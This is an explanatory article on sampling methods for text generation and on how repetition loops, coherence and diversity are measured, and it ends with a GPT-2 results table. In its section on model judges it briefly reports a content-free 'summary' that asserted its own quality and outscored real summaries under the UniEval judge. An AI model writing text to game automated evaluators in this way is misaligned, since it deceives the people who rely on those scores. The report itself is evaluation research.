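# Sampling methods for text generation: temperature, top-k, nucleus and typical sampling as remedies for repetition, and their effect on coherence

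## How the next token is chosen, and how repetition and coherence are measured

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. A separate procedure, the decoding method, uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the text ends or reaches a length limit.

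Always picking the most probable token often makes the text repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit. Drawing tokens at random mostly prevents this, but it occasionally picks an unsuitable token that makes the text incoherent. Sampling methods are designed to keep enough randomness to avoid repetition while preserving coherence, which is how well a text holds together and fits its prompt.

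Temperature, the oldest of these methods, dates from work on neural networks in 1985. Top-k sampling became popular in 2018 through research on story generation. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, followed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which tested it on OpenAI's GPT-2. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes nucleus sampling as the default in deployed conversational systems. However, users of the largest commercial models have been losing control over these settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advised developers to leave temperature at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping. From Gemini 3.6 Flash on, Google ignores temperature, top-k and top-p settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default value. People who run open-weight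 models on their own machines still have to choose these settings themselves.

### From scores to a token

The context is all the text the model has before it, its own earlier output included. For each context the model computes one raw score per token v, the logit z(v). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

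The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1, which gives the next-token distribution. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even absurd continuations have a small chance of being chosen.

Suppose the vocabulary had only six tokens, A to F, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Greedy decoding is deterministic and always takes the most probable token, here A. However, choosing the most probable token at each step need not produce the most probable text. If the most probable continuation after A has probability 0.30 and the most probable one after B has 0.90, the path through A has probability 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 and the path through B has 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225.

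Beam search looks further ahead by holding a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width), extending each by every token in the vocabulary, and keeping the most probable results. With a width of two, it would find the path through B. Every added token lowers the probability of the whole text, so implementations often correct for length, for instance by dividing the log-probability by a power of the number of tokens. Beam search works well in translation, where the input largely fixes the output. In open-ended generation, such as story writing, where many continuations are acceptable, Aboulalaâ notes that the most probable sequence is often short, repetitive or bland.

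Pure sampling draws the next token from the model's unmodified distribution. Each token gets a segment of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability: A occupies 0 to 0.40, B 0.40 to 0.65, C 0.65 to 0.80, and so on. The computer generates a uniform random number and picks the token whose segment contains it, so 0.72 selects C. If the six probabilities stayed the same for ten steps, greedy decoding would write ten As, and pure sampling would do so about once in 9,500 attempts.

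Pure sampling causes trouble because it sometimes picks from the tail, the thousands of tokens that each have a very small probability. Aboulalaâ roughly estimates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability in total, a text of 500 tokens has about a one in four million chance of containing no tail tokens. Once picked, a tail token stays in the context, and the model computes all later probabilities with it there.

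### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

P_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T).

This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and T = 2 takes their square roots. Top-k and nucleus sampling work by truncation: they discard some tokens and rescale the rest. If V is the candidate set, the tokens left after truncation, and S is the sum of their original probabilities, then

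P′(v) = P(v)/S for v in V, and 0 otherwise.

In top-k sampling, V contains the k most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, V is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Locally typical sampling and min-p sampling also truncate and rescale the distribution, but they use different rules to choose which tokens to keep.

| Token | Unchanged (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 |
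|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.615 | 0.277 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.219 | 0.313 | 0.278 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.086 | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.111 |
| E | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.088 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. A starts out ten times as probable as F; at T = 0.5 it is a hundred times as probable, and at T = 2 only about three times. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperature never removes a token, and at T = 2 the probability of F more than doubles. In a real vocabulary, thousands of unlikely tokens gain probability at once, so practitioners usually combine temperature with truncation.

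With p = 0.85, nucleus sampling keeps A to D, since A, B and C sum to 0.80 and D brings the total to 0.90. For this distribution, nucleus and top-k differ by one token, but they can differ more when the distribution is more peaked or flatter. After "The capital of France is", one of Aboulalaâ's examples, nearly all the probability is on one token. If the six values are 0.95, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, top-k with k = 3 still admits two wrong answers, while the nucleus shrinks to A alone. After "The story begins with", many continuations are about equally good. If the values are 0.18, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16, the nucleus keeps all six tokens, while top-k discards three that are hardly worse than the ones it keeps and together hold 48% of the probability. A larger k would keep more of the good story continuations but also admit more wrong answers about the capital. Holtzman and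 colleagues argued from GPT-2's distributions that a small k risks bland text where the distribution is flat, while a large k admits unsuitable tokens where it is peaked, and rescaling then raises their probabilities.

The order matters when these methods are combined, and temperature is usually applied first, then top-k, then the nucleus rule. At T = 0.5, A and B have a combined probability of 0.855, so a nucleus with p = 0.85 keeps only those two tokens. At T = 2, the first four tokens reach only 0.805, so the nucleus grows to five. Top-k keeps A, B and C in both cases. A reported value of p is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

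### Three things called repetition

The literature uses "repetition" for three faults. In a loop, the same phrase or passage recurs word for word indefinitely. A text can also keep returning to the same idea in new words, as when each paragraph of an essay restates the opening point. Finally, a model can produce texts that are individually free of repetition but resemble one another, as when a hundred requests for a story produce a hundred variations on the same one.

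Looping within a text and sameness between texts can each occur without the other. Texts that each loop on a different phrase may have little in common, and a hundred near-identical stories may contain no loops. The causes also differ. Loops depend heavily on the decoding method, whereas *Narrative Flattening* (2026) traces a loss of thematic, emotional and stylistic variation in model-written fiction to post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Anyone who claims that a sampling method "reduces repetition" therefore has to say which fault they mean and how they measured it.

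### Counting repeats

Holtzman and colleagues counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times. The share of such texts is easy to interpret, but it depends on text length. Their texts stopped at 200 tokens, so they could not count loops that would have started later. In the same experiments, beam search appeared to loop less as the beam grew wider, largely because the texts became shorter. The measure also excludes texts that loop for a while and then stop looping.

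A more graded score counts n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, defined

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

"The cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat" contains nine 4-grams, six of them different, so its seq-rep-4 is 1 − 6/9, or 0.33. Replacing the second half with "a feline rested upon a rug" lowers the score to zero, because the measure doesn't detect ideas repeated in different words. Zero isn't the right target, since people repeat names and set phrases. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeated 4-gram score of about 0.02 for the human-written Wikipedia paragraphs it used as a baseline.

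*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU to measure how similar the texts in a collection are to one another. It adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many n-grams a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each generated text against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means the texts resemble one another. The value depends strongly on the maximum n-gram length. In *Texygen*'s results, the same model scored 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with n-grams of up to five. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match. *GenAug* (2020), a paper on augmenting training data for text generators, uses Self-BLEU to measure diversity between continuations and the ratio of different words to total words to measure diversity within one. Like seq-rep-n, Self-BLEU measures shared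 wording, so texts that retell the same plot in different words would look diverse.

None of these scores measures the quality of a text, and a generator of random tokens would do very well on all of them. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) observe in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that researchers rarely use diversity measures alone, because greater diversity can lower quality.

Seq-rep-n and Self-BLEU also don't measure long-range coherence. If the sentences of a good story are shuffled, only the few n-grams that cross sentence boundaries change, so both scores stay nearly the same even though the story no longer makes sense. *Narrative Flattening* uses this shuffle as a control. It measures how much the distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences varies over a story, then recomputes the figure for 200 shuffled versions. Any excess over the shuffled values must come from the sentence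 order. Human continuations had this ordered structure, but continuations by models at the last post-training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, retained little of it.

### Perplexity of generated text

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. In the six-token example, A has a surprisal of 0.92 and F has a surprisal of 3.22. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of its average surprisal under some model. When the text is written by humans, perplexity measures how well the model predicts it, and lower is better. Many papers also report the perplexity of model-generated text, where it has to be interpreted differently.

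If the six probabilities held at every step, greedy decoding would produce only As, with a perplexity of 1/0.40 = 2.5. For pure sampling, the average surprisal (the entropy of the distribution) is 1.53, which gives a perplexity of about 4.6. Ranking text by lowest perplexity would therefore favor the repeated As. For this reason, Holtzman and colleagues argued that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, which for GPT-2 was far higher than that of greedy output.

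Text can have almost the same perplexity as human writing and still be rubbish. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al. (2021) built a deliberately bad generator that picked the first 15% of each text's tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, then chose each further token to steer the running perplexity towards the human value. Its output was rubbish, but its perplexity was within 0.05 of the human figure. He et al. used a cruder method, stringing together random picks from the ten most frequent 4-grams in a set of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 Large assigned these strings a perplexity of 4.5, against 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs, because the last tokens in each 4-gram were highly predictable from the ones just before, which was enough to lower the average.

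Perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring. He et al. generated text with GPT-2 models of three sizes and scored each model's text with all three. The small model gave its own text the lowest perplexity, 21.1, compared with 24.4 for the large model's text. OPT-2.7b, a model from outside the GPT-2 family, gave the large model's text a lower perplexity than the small model's, 17.2 compared with 24.2.

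The reverse test, which measures how probable human text is under the generator and its decoding method, breaks down when the decoding method truncates the distribution. With k = 3 in the six-token example, D has probability zero, so a single D in the human text makes the perplexity infinite. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, call this perhaps too harsh a penalty for an otherwise good generator.

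Papers from 2026 still report perplexity, but alongside more measures. *RangeSWA* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by a different process called diffusion, interprets perplexity together with 4-gram repetition and word entropy, because a low perplexity may come from heavy repetition. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) shows that these extra measures may not help. The paper made up an explanation with no content and designed it to do well on the other standard statistics too. Its perplexity was 17.4, close to the 15.1 of a real explanation.

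Perplexity carries some information about coherence, since it got worse when He and colleagues switched the order of sentences within paragraphs. But it is an average over tokens, and nearby words largely determine most of them, while a contradiction between the first page and the tenth affects only a few. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports work by Ilinykh and colleagues, who scored 60 human stories and a set of model-written ones on five aspects of narrative coherence, such as whether characters persist through the story. The human stories had the highest combined coherence and also substantially higher perplexity than those of every model. Sixty stories is a small sample, and the five aspects are only one definition of coherence, but the result is hard to reconcile with treating low perplexity as a sign of coherence.

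### MAUVE

MAUVE compares a collection of human text with a collection of generated text, and is meant to capture two kinds of error in a single number. The model may produce text that people would not write, such as repetitive loops, or it may fail to produce kinds of text that people do write, because truncation has removed them or because its outputs are too alike.

The calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(X|Y), which measures how badly distribution Y predicts draws from distribution X. It becomes infinite when Y gives zero probability to something that X produces. To get around this, Pillutla and colleagues compare both the human distribution H and the model's distribution M with a mixture of the two, R = λH + (1 − λ)M. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points

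(exp(−c·KL(M|R)), exp(−c·KL(H|R)))

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It reaches 1 only when the two distributions are identical. Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so in practice GPT-2 Large converts each text into a vector, an algorithm sorts the vectors into 500 clusters, and the comparison runs on the share of human and generated texts in each cluster.

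On web text from GPT-2, greedy decoding had a MAUVE score of 0.016, pure sampling 0.882 and nucleus sampling 0.940. Across eight combinations of model size and decoding method, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with human judgements of which text seemed more human-like. The correlation was 0.81 for perplexity, 0.60 for Self-BLEU and −0.17 for the repetition score. The last figure is weak evidence against the repetition score, because all eight combinations used pure or nucleus sampling and presumably produced few loops.

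Pimentel and colleagues later showed that MAUVE's usefulness comes mostly from its clusters. Its elaborate curve is unnecessary, since simpler divergences over the same clusters did as well or better. The evidence conflicts on what the clusters respond to. Pimentel and colleagues found that reordering sentences noticeably changed a text's cluster, which suggests some sensitivity to coherence, while deleting every "the" and "a" had little effect. Tianxing He and colleagues switched sentences in Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the MAUVE score did not fall as it should have. They had left the final sentence in place, which may explain the difference, because MAUVE takes its vector from a text's last token. In another of their tests, which supports this explanation, ten random tokens at the start of each text lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.949, while ten at the end lowered it to 0.005.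 With vectors from a different model, RoBERTa, errors at the start lowered the score sharply, but switched sentences still did not. With vectors from a third model, ELECTRA, MAUVE passed both tests. A MAUVE score computed with the original GPT-2 vectors is therefore weak evidence about whether the end of a text fits its beginning.

### Human ratings and model judges

Human readers can judge coherence directly if they have enough text. Pillutla and colleagues showed crowd workers a prompt and two continuations and asked which was more natural, more sensible and more interesting, collecting 90 ratings for each pair of settings. They capped the continuations at 256 tokens, roughly 190 words, because earlier work had found that people struggle to evaluate longer texts. Ratings of such short passages cannot show whether a story is still consistent with its opening after ten pages.

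A rater who sees one text at a time also can't tell whether the model writes the same thing for everyone. Holtzman and colleagues addressed this with HUSE, a score from an earlier paper. HUSE uses a classifier trained to tell human from generated text using only each text's probability under the model and how typical human raters found it. A higher score means the two kinds of text are harder to tell apart. Truncation is a problem for this measure too, because top-k and nucleus sampling give most tokens zero probability and so first scored nearly zero. The published scores are for versions that mix in 10% of the original distribution, which differ slightly from the samplers people use.

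A model judge is a language model used in place of a human reader. It receives a text and a question, such as whether the text is coherent, and returns a score. Judges are inexpensive and can take in long texts, so they are appealing for texts that are hardest for people to rate. He and colleagues tested an early judge, UniEval, on summaries of news articles. They submitted a "summary" that contained no news, only the statement that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. UniEval gave it 0.905 overall, higher than the 0.864 it gave the genuine human-written summaries.

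## Repeated-phrase experiments: why a loop is hard to leave

A phrase becomes more probable each time it appears in the context, which keeps a loop going. Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase in GPT-2's context and found that the probability of the next copy rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, including phrases they sampled at random instead of taking from human text.

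### How fast the probability rises

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They did this for every token in sentences repeated up to 100 times, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens in each set were more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off.

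With repetition, the probability of real sentences rose faster than that of random strings, which start out less probable. This makes loops a problem for greedy decoding, because it writes the high-probability sentences that reinforce themselves most. The model can't have learned to loop from seeing many examples, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training corpus immediately repeat the one before.

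Newer models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on sentences repeated up to 200 times. The probability of the repeated tokens rose steeply over the first few copies and in most models kept rising slowly afterwards. After 200 copies, the typical token's probability ranged from about 0.9975 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 0.99999998 in Gemma-2-9B.

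### Where the rise comes from

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, traced repetition to language itself. They approximated a language model by a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. If B is the matrix of probabilities for moving from one word to another, and m is the average number of words that can follow a given word, their measure of repetition is

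R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / m^k, with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3, ...

The trace, tr, adds up the chances of returning to the starting word after 2k steps. Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so m = 1 and R can become infinite. R also tends to be large when many words lead to the same next word with high probability, which Fu and colleagues called the high inflow problem. Repetition fell when they merged such pairs, for instance "involved in", into single tokens.

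However, a Markov chain can't produce the effect that Holtzman and colleagues observed, because in such a chain "oranges" is exactly as probable after the hundredth "love" as after the first. Xu and colleagues made this objection, and it seems decisive against the chain as an explanation of why loops persist, though the chain may still help explain how text first returns to a phrase. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) then cast doubt on inflow as the cause and pointed instead to repetition in the training data. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeated in the training data worked about as well as the original method, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs didn't help.

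Researchers have found components in language models that copy earlier text. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, use attention heads to pass information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how two of these heads together complete the name "Michael Jordan". When the name first appears, a head in an early layer adds to the "Jordan" position the information that the previous token was "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find "Jordan" and make it more probable as the next token. This process needs only a match in the context, which would explain why even random strings reinforce themselves.

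Disabling these heads removed most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its context, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). The same ability lets a model use a name or format introduced earlier, so removing it altogether would be undesirable. The pair of heads fully accounts for the copying only in a model with two layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

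Induction heads are probably only part of the explanation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "repetition neurons", some of which detect a repeating pattern while others, nearer the output, promote copying it. It also describes a second kind of loop, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as newlines. This kind appears very early in training and needs no repeated text in the prompt.

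The training-data and copying-circuit explanations may be compatible. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites evidence that induction heads form only if word pairs repeat often enough in the training text. It also notes that each causal experiment used only a few models, trained for that experiment with a single recipe, so it is still unclear how much each factor contributes in general.

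### The arithmetic of escape

Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase. At every position, the token that continues the loop has probability 0.98 and twenty other tokens have 0.001 each. Pure sampling completes another copy with probability 0.98^10 = 0.82, so it has an 18% chance of leaving the loop during each copy. A temperature of 0.7 cuts the probability of each of the twenty alternatives from 0.001 to about 0.00005.

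| Method | Chance of leaving, per token | Chance of leaving, per ten-token phrase | Further complete copies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 2% | 18% | 4.5 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.1% | 1% | 93 |
| T = 1.5 | 17% | 84% | 0.2 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 2% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | no end |
| T = 1.5, then nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13% | 76% | 0.3 |

Nucleus sampling never leaves the loop, because the loop token alone reaches the 0.95 threshold and is therefore the only candidate. Top-k keeps all 21 tokens, so it behaves like pure sampling. In a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens would share the remaining 2%, and top-k would keep only 39 of them. However, any k of at least 2 still keeps at least one token that leaves the loop.

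The last row assumes that the software applies temperature before truncating. A temperature of 1.5 lowers the loop token's probability to 0.83, and the nucleus then includes fifteen alternatives. If the software truncates first, only the loop token is left, and no temperature can bring the others back. Chen and Wang report that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, truncates first by default, while the transformers library applies temperature first.

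The example simplifies by using the same distribution at every position. Suppose instead that nine of the ten tokens had probability 0.999 and one had 0.80. Pure sampling would have a 21% chance of leaving the loop during each copy of the phrase, much as before, but nucleus sampling could now leave too, at the one uncertain token. Nucleus sampling is unable to leave the loop only if every token in the phrase has a probability of at least p.

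### Escapes in practice

Holtzman and colleagues published an example that seems to contradict the table. They continued one opening with several decoding methods and wrote that only pure sampling and nucleus sampling could escape the repetition loop. An uncertain token somewhere in the phrase would explain an escape. But each method generated its own continuation, so nucleus sampling may never have entered the loop, and a single example can't show which happened.

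Chen and Wang's measurements suggest that nucleus sampling can leave a loop early but usually not after many copies. Because the text inside a loop is known in advance, they could run it through a model once and multiply the probabilities instead of waiting for real loops to occur. They call a position locked if truncation leaves only the token that continues the loop. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the typical position was locked after a single copy. The most uncertain positions took much longer, and half of the sentences were locked at every position only after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. By the end of the test, nucleus sampling had locked between 71% and 100% of the phrases, and pure sampling had locked none. Min-p sampling did about the same, locking at least 85% in every model.

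Lowering the temperature makes this worse. With T = 0.7 applied before a nucleus of p = 0.9, an original probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position, and loops locked earlier in all eleven models.

Fu and colleagues predicted in 2020 that top-k and nucleus sampling could worsen repetition at a fixed temperature, because truncation gives the discarded probability to the tokens that are already most likely. Their argument was about an upper limit on R, and that limit can rise while actual repetition stays the same. Their experiments also didn't isolate the effect of truncation, because they retuned the temperature for each method. The locking results are better evidence for the prediction, at least once a loop has started.

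Even when a model can leave a loop, its chance of doing so may be too small to matter. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving under pure sampling ranged from about 10% per copy in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. Chen and Wang also had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B write lists, tables and other structured text, up to 3,000 tokens each. At the recommended settings, which combine T = 0.6 with truncation, 59 and 54 of 360 texts looped until they hit the limit. At the same temperature without truncation, 53 and 40 did. With T = 1 and no truncation, only 24 and 0 did. The low temperature therefore seems to have contributed more to the looping than the truncation. However, Llama produced only 47% of the requested list items under pure sampling, against 66% at the recommended settings.

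Randomness is much more effective at preventing a loop than at ending one. Suppose a ten-token sentence has appeared once, and each of its tokens now has a probability of 0.7. Greedy decoding will repeat the sentence with certainty, pure sampling will do so about 3% of the time, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 about 5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a different token usually ends the repetition because what follows no longer matches the earlier sentence. They add that sampled sentences start out less probable and so reinforce themselves less. Once a loop is established, the tokens that would end it lie in the low-probability tail, which truncation removes.

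### Training against repetition

Some remedies change the model's probabilities directly. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* argued that the usual training objective is at fault, since it only rewards the model for giving the correct next token a high probability. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for wrong repeats:

loss = −log P(x) − α Σ log(1 − P(c)).

Here x is the correct next token, c runs over all other tokens already in the context, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a second stage, the model generates its own continuations, and the same kind of penalty applies to every token in a repeated n-gram.

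With greedy decoding, the two stages together reduced the share of repeated 4-grams from 0.442 to 0.058, compared with 0.006 in human text. Perplexity on human text rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Applying only the second stage to GPT-2 cut repeated 4-grams from 0.506 to 0.042. Crowd workers chose the new model's beam search output over nucleus sampling from the ordinary model 59% of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers chose it 83% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

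Xu and colleagues later found that unlikelihood training did not remove the feedback. When they fed repeated sentences to a model trained this way, the probability of the next copy still rose almost every time. The model's output also often had little to do with the prompt. Their own method, DITTO, trains the model on artificial loops to give each copy half the probability of the one before. After this training, the probability of another copy dropped rapidly as copies accumulated. Under greedy decoding, immediate loops became rarer, but 22% of 4-grams were still repeats, against 7.6% with unlikelihood training. Human raters nevertheless preferred DITTO's greedy output 65% of the time.

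With nucleus sampling, the ordinary model repeated itself only slightly more than human text does. Its rate of repeated 4-grams was 1.4%, compared with 1.1% for human text and 0.98% for the DITTO-trained model. Raters still preferred text from the DITTO-trained model to the ordinary model's 65% of the time, so the training apparently improved something besides repetition.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

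People who can't retrain a model can change its logits during generation. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance. The older repetition penalty divides the positive logits of those tokens by a constant and multiplies the negative ones by it. N-gram blocking prevents any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice.

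In the worked example, a presence penalty of 1 lowers the loop token's probability from 0.98 to 0.947, assuming the twenty alternatives haven't appeared before. That is just low enough for nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 to include an alternative again. But the loop token's probability before the penalty keeps rising while the penalty stays the same, and at 0.99 nucleus sampling again excludes every alternative. Chen and Wang found the same pattern in real models. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the phrases locked. A frequency penalty that counted only the last 64 tokens also left most phrases locked, because a token can appear only so many times in a short window, which limits the penalty.

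A frequency penalty that counted the whole context broke the loop for every phrase, because the penalty grows with each repetition. But it also grows for commas, newlines and anything else a text legitimately reuses. Even with a weak version that looked back 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the requested items, down from 66% without the penalty.

### DRY and its side effects

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", targets repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several programs for running models locally have adopted it. For each candidate token, DRY checks whether the last n tokens have occurred earlier in the context followed by that same token. If n is at least L, it subtracts

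λ · b^(n − L)

from the token's logit. With the common settings λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and L = 2, a match of two tokens costs 0.8, a match of five costs 4.3 and a match of ten costs 70. In the worked example, a match of five would already reduce the loop token from 0.98 to about 0.40. To protect formatting, matches can't extend across "sequence breakers", which by default are newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks.

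Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They counted how often a new token extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had occurred before. DRY reduced this rate from 12.4% to 6.5%, compared with 8.3% for the repetition penalty, 9.7% for the frequency penalty and 11.2% for the presence penalty. Random changes to the logits, made as often as DRY's but without looking for matches, left it at 12.1%. The measure includes harmless repeats as well as loops, so the 47% reduction may not apply to loops alone.

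N-gram blocking reduced the rate further, to 4.3%, but lowered Llama-3-70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than ten percentage points. DRY barely changed that model's score, from 92.1% to 92.0%. In a blind comparison, human raters judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of cases and worse in 7%. They also much preferred DRY's formatting to that of the repetition penalty, which some said had broken bulleted lists.

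Chen and Wang found a weakness in DRY's sequence breakers. If a loop has only short runs of tokens between breakers, no match can grow long, and the penalty stops growing. With runs of at most six tokens, the penalty never exceeds 4.3, however often the loop repeats. In their tests, 61% of such phrases stayed locked under DRY, against 0.2% of phrases with runs of eight tokens. When six models generated text freely, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had runs of seven tokens or fewer. This matters most for lists, tables and data formats such as JSON, where breakers are frequent. At the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured texts and in none of its prose.

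Removing DRY's sequence breakers eliminated these loops but roughly halved the share of valid JSON. Chen and Wang instead added a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, regardless of breakers. Across 1,800 structured texts from five models, 348 contained a loop at the recommended settings, 167 with DRY, and 34 with DRY plus the new penalty. None of those 34 loops ran to the length limit.

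They also found that DRY reduced accuracy much more than Weidmann and colleagues had reported. On GSM8K, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 94.4% to 91.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 83.4% to 78.3%. On MATH-500, a harder set, Qwen3-4B fell from 83.0% to 68.8% and Llama-3.1-8B from 50.2% to 38.8%. Mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY penalizes the reuse. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. The smaller models and harder problems may account for the disagreement between the two papers. DRY's search range explains part of it, since shortening the range to 1,024 tokens, the setting Weidmann and colleagues used, recovered 5 of the 14.2 points Qwen3-4B had lost on MATH-500.

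Without DRY's penalty for long matches, the new penalty kept accuracy at the level of the recommended settings. Loops occurred in 92 of the 1,800 structured texts, and one ran to the limit. The new penalty still interfered when a user wanted repetition. When asked to repeat given passages word for word, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts without a penalty, 29 with DRY and 76 with the new penalty alone.

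## The GPT-2 experiments that introduced nucleus sampling

Top-k sampling became popular on little evidence. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained a model to write stories from short premises, using 303,358 stories that Reddit users had written in response to one another's prompts. To generate a story, they drew each word from the ten most probable. They rejected beam search because it produced short text full of stock phrases. They also rejected sampling from the whole vocabulary because it sometimes picks a very unlikely word, and such mistakes don't appear in the human text the model was trained on.

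Fan and colleagues found top-k sampling "substantially more effective than beam search" but gave no figures, and their human evaluations compared model designs, not sampling methods. Repetition remained a problem even though the stories were only 150 words long. In one story, a woman's hand, hands, fingers and lips all shake in turn. They observed that the model often focused on what it had just generated.

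In February 2019, OpenAI presented GPT-2 with impressive samples, including a widely shared news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, generated the report using top-k sampling with k = 40 and picked it from ten attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it had chosen its samples by hand, so they showed what top-k sampling could produce but not how reliably. It also reported that the model sometimes repeated itself or changed topic unnaturally, and that about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable.

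### The main comparison

Holtzman and colleagues ran the unicorn prompt through GPT-2 Large with other decoding methods. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle, including the quotation "Lunch, marge."

The prompts in the main experiment were the openings of web pages that were not in GPT-2's training data, each up to 40 tokens long. GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. As before, a text counts as a loop if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times.

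| Method | Loops | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 | 0.44 | – |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| T = 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
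| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

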